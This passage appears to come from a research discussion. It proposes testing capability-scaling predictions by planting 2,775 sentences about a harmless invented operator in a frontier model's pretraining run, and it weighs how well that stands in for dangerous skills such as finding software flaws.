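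Even if the predictions held for models of up to 32 billion parameters, a frontier model might be more than ten times as large. A developer could test the predictions at that scale by planting the same operator in a frontier run and comparing the published curve with the result. The four groups require only 2,775 sentences about ⊗, a negligible addition to a corpus like the 15.1 trillion tokens of *K2-Horizon*, and the knowledge is harmless.

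This would mean extrapolating from a harmless skill to a dangerous one in the same model, instead of from small models to large ones. It avoids the differences in size, pretraining and algorithm, which are the hardest to reproduce in a toy experiment. But recalling a random answer would still differ from carrying out a method with many steps. The researchers could narrow that gap by adding problems that feed the result of one ⊗ into the next, though a chain of lookups would still be much simpler than finding a flaw in real software.
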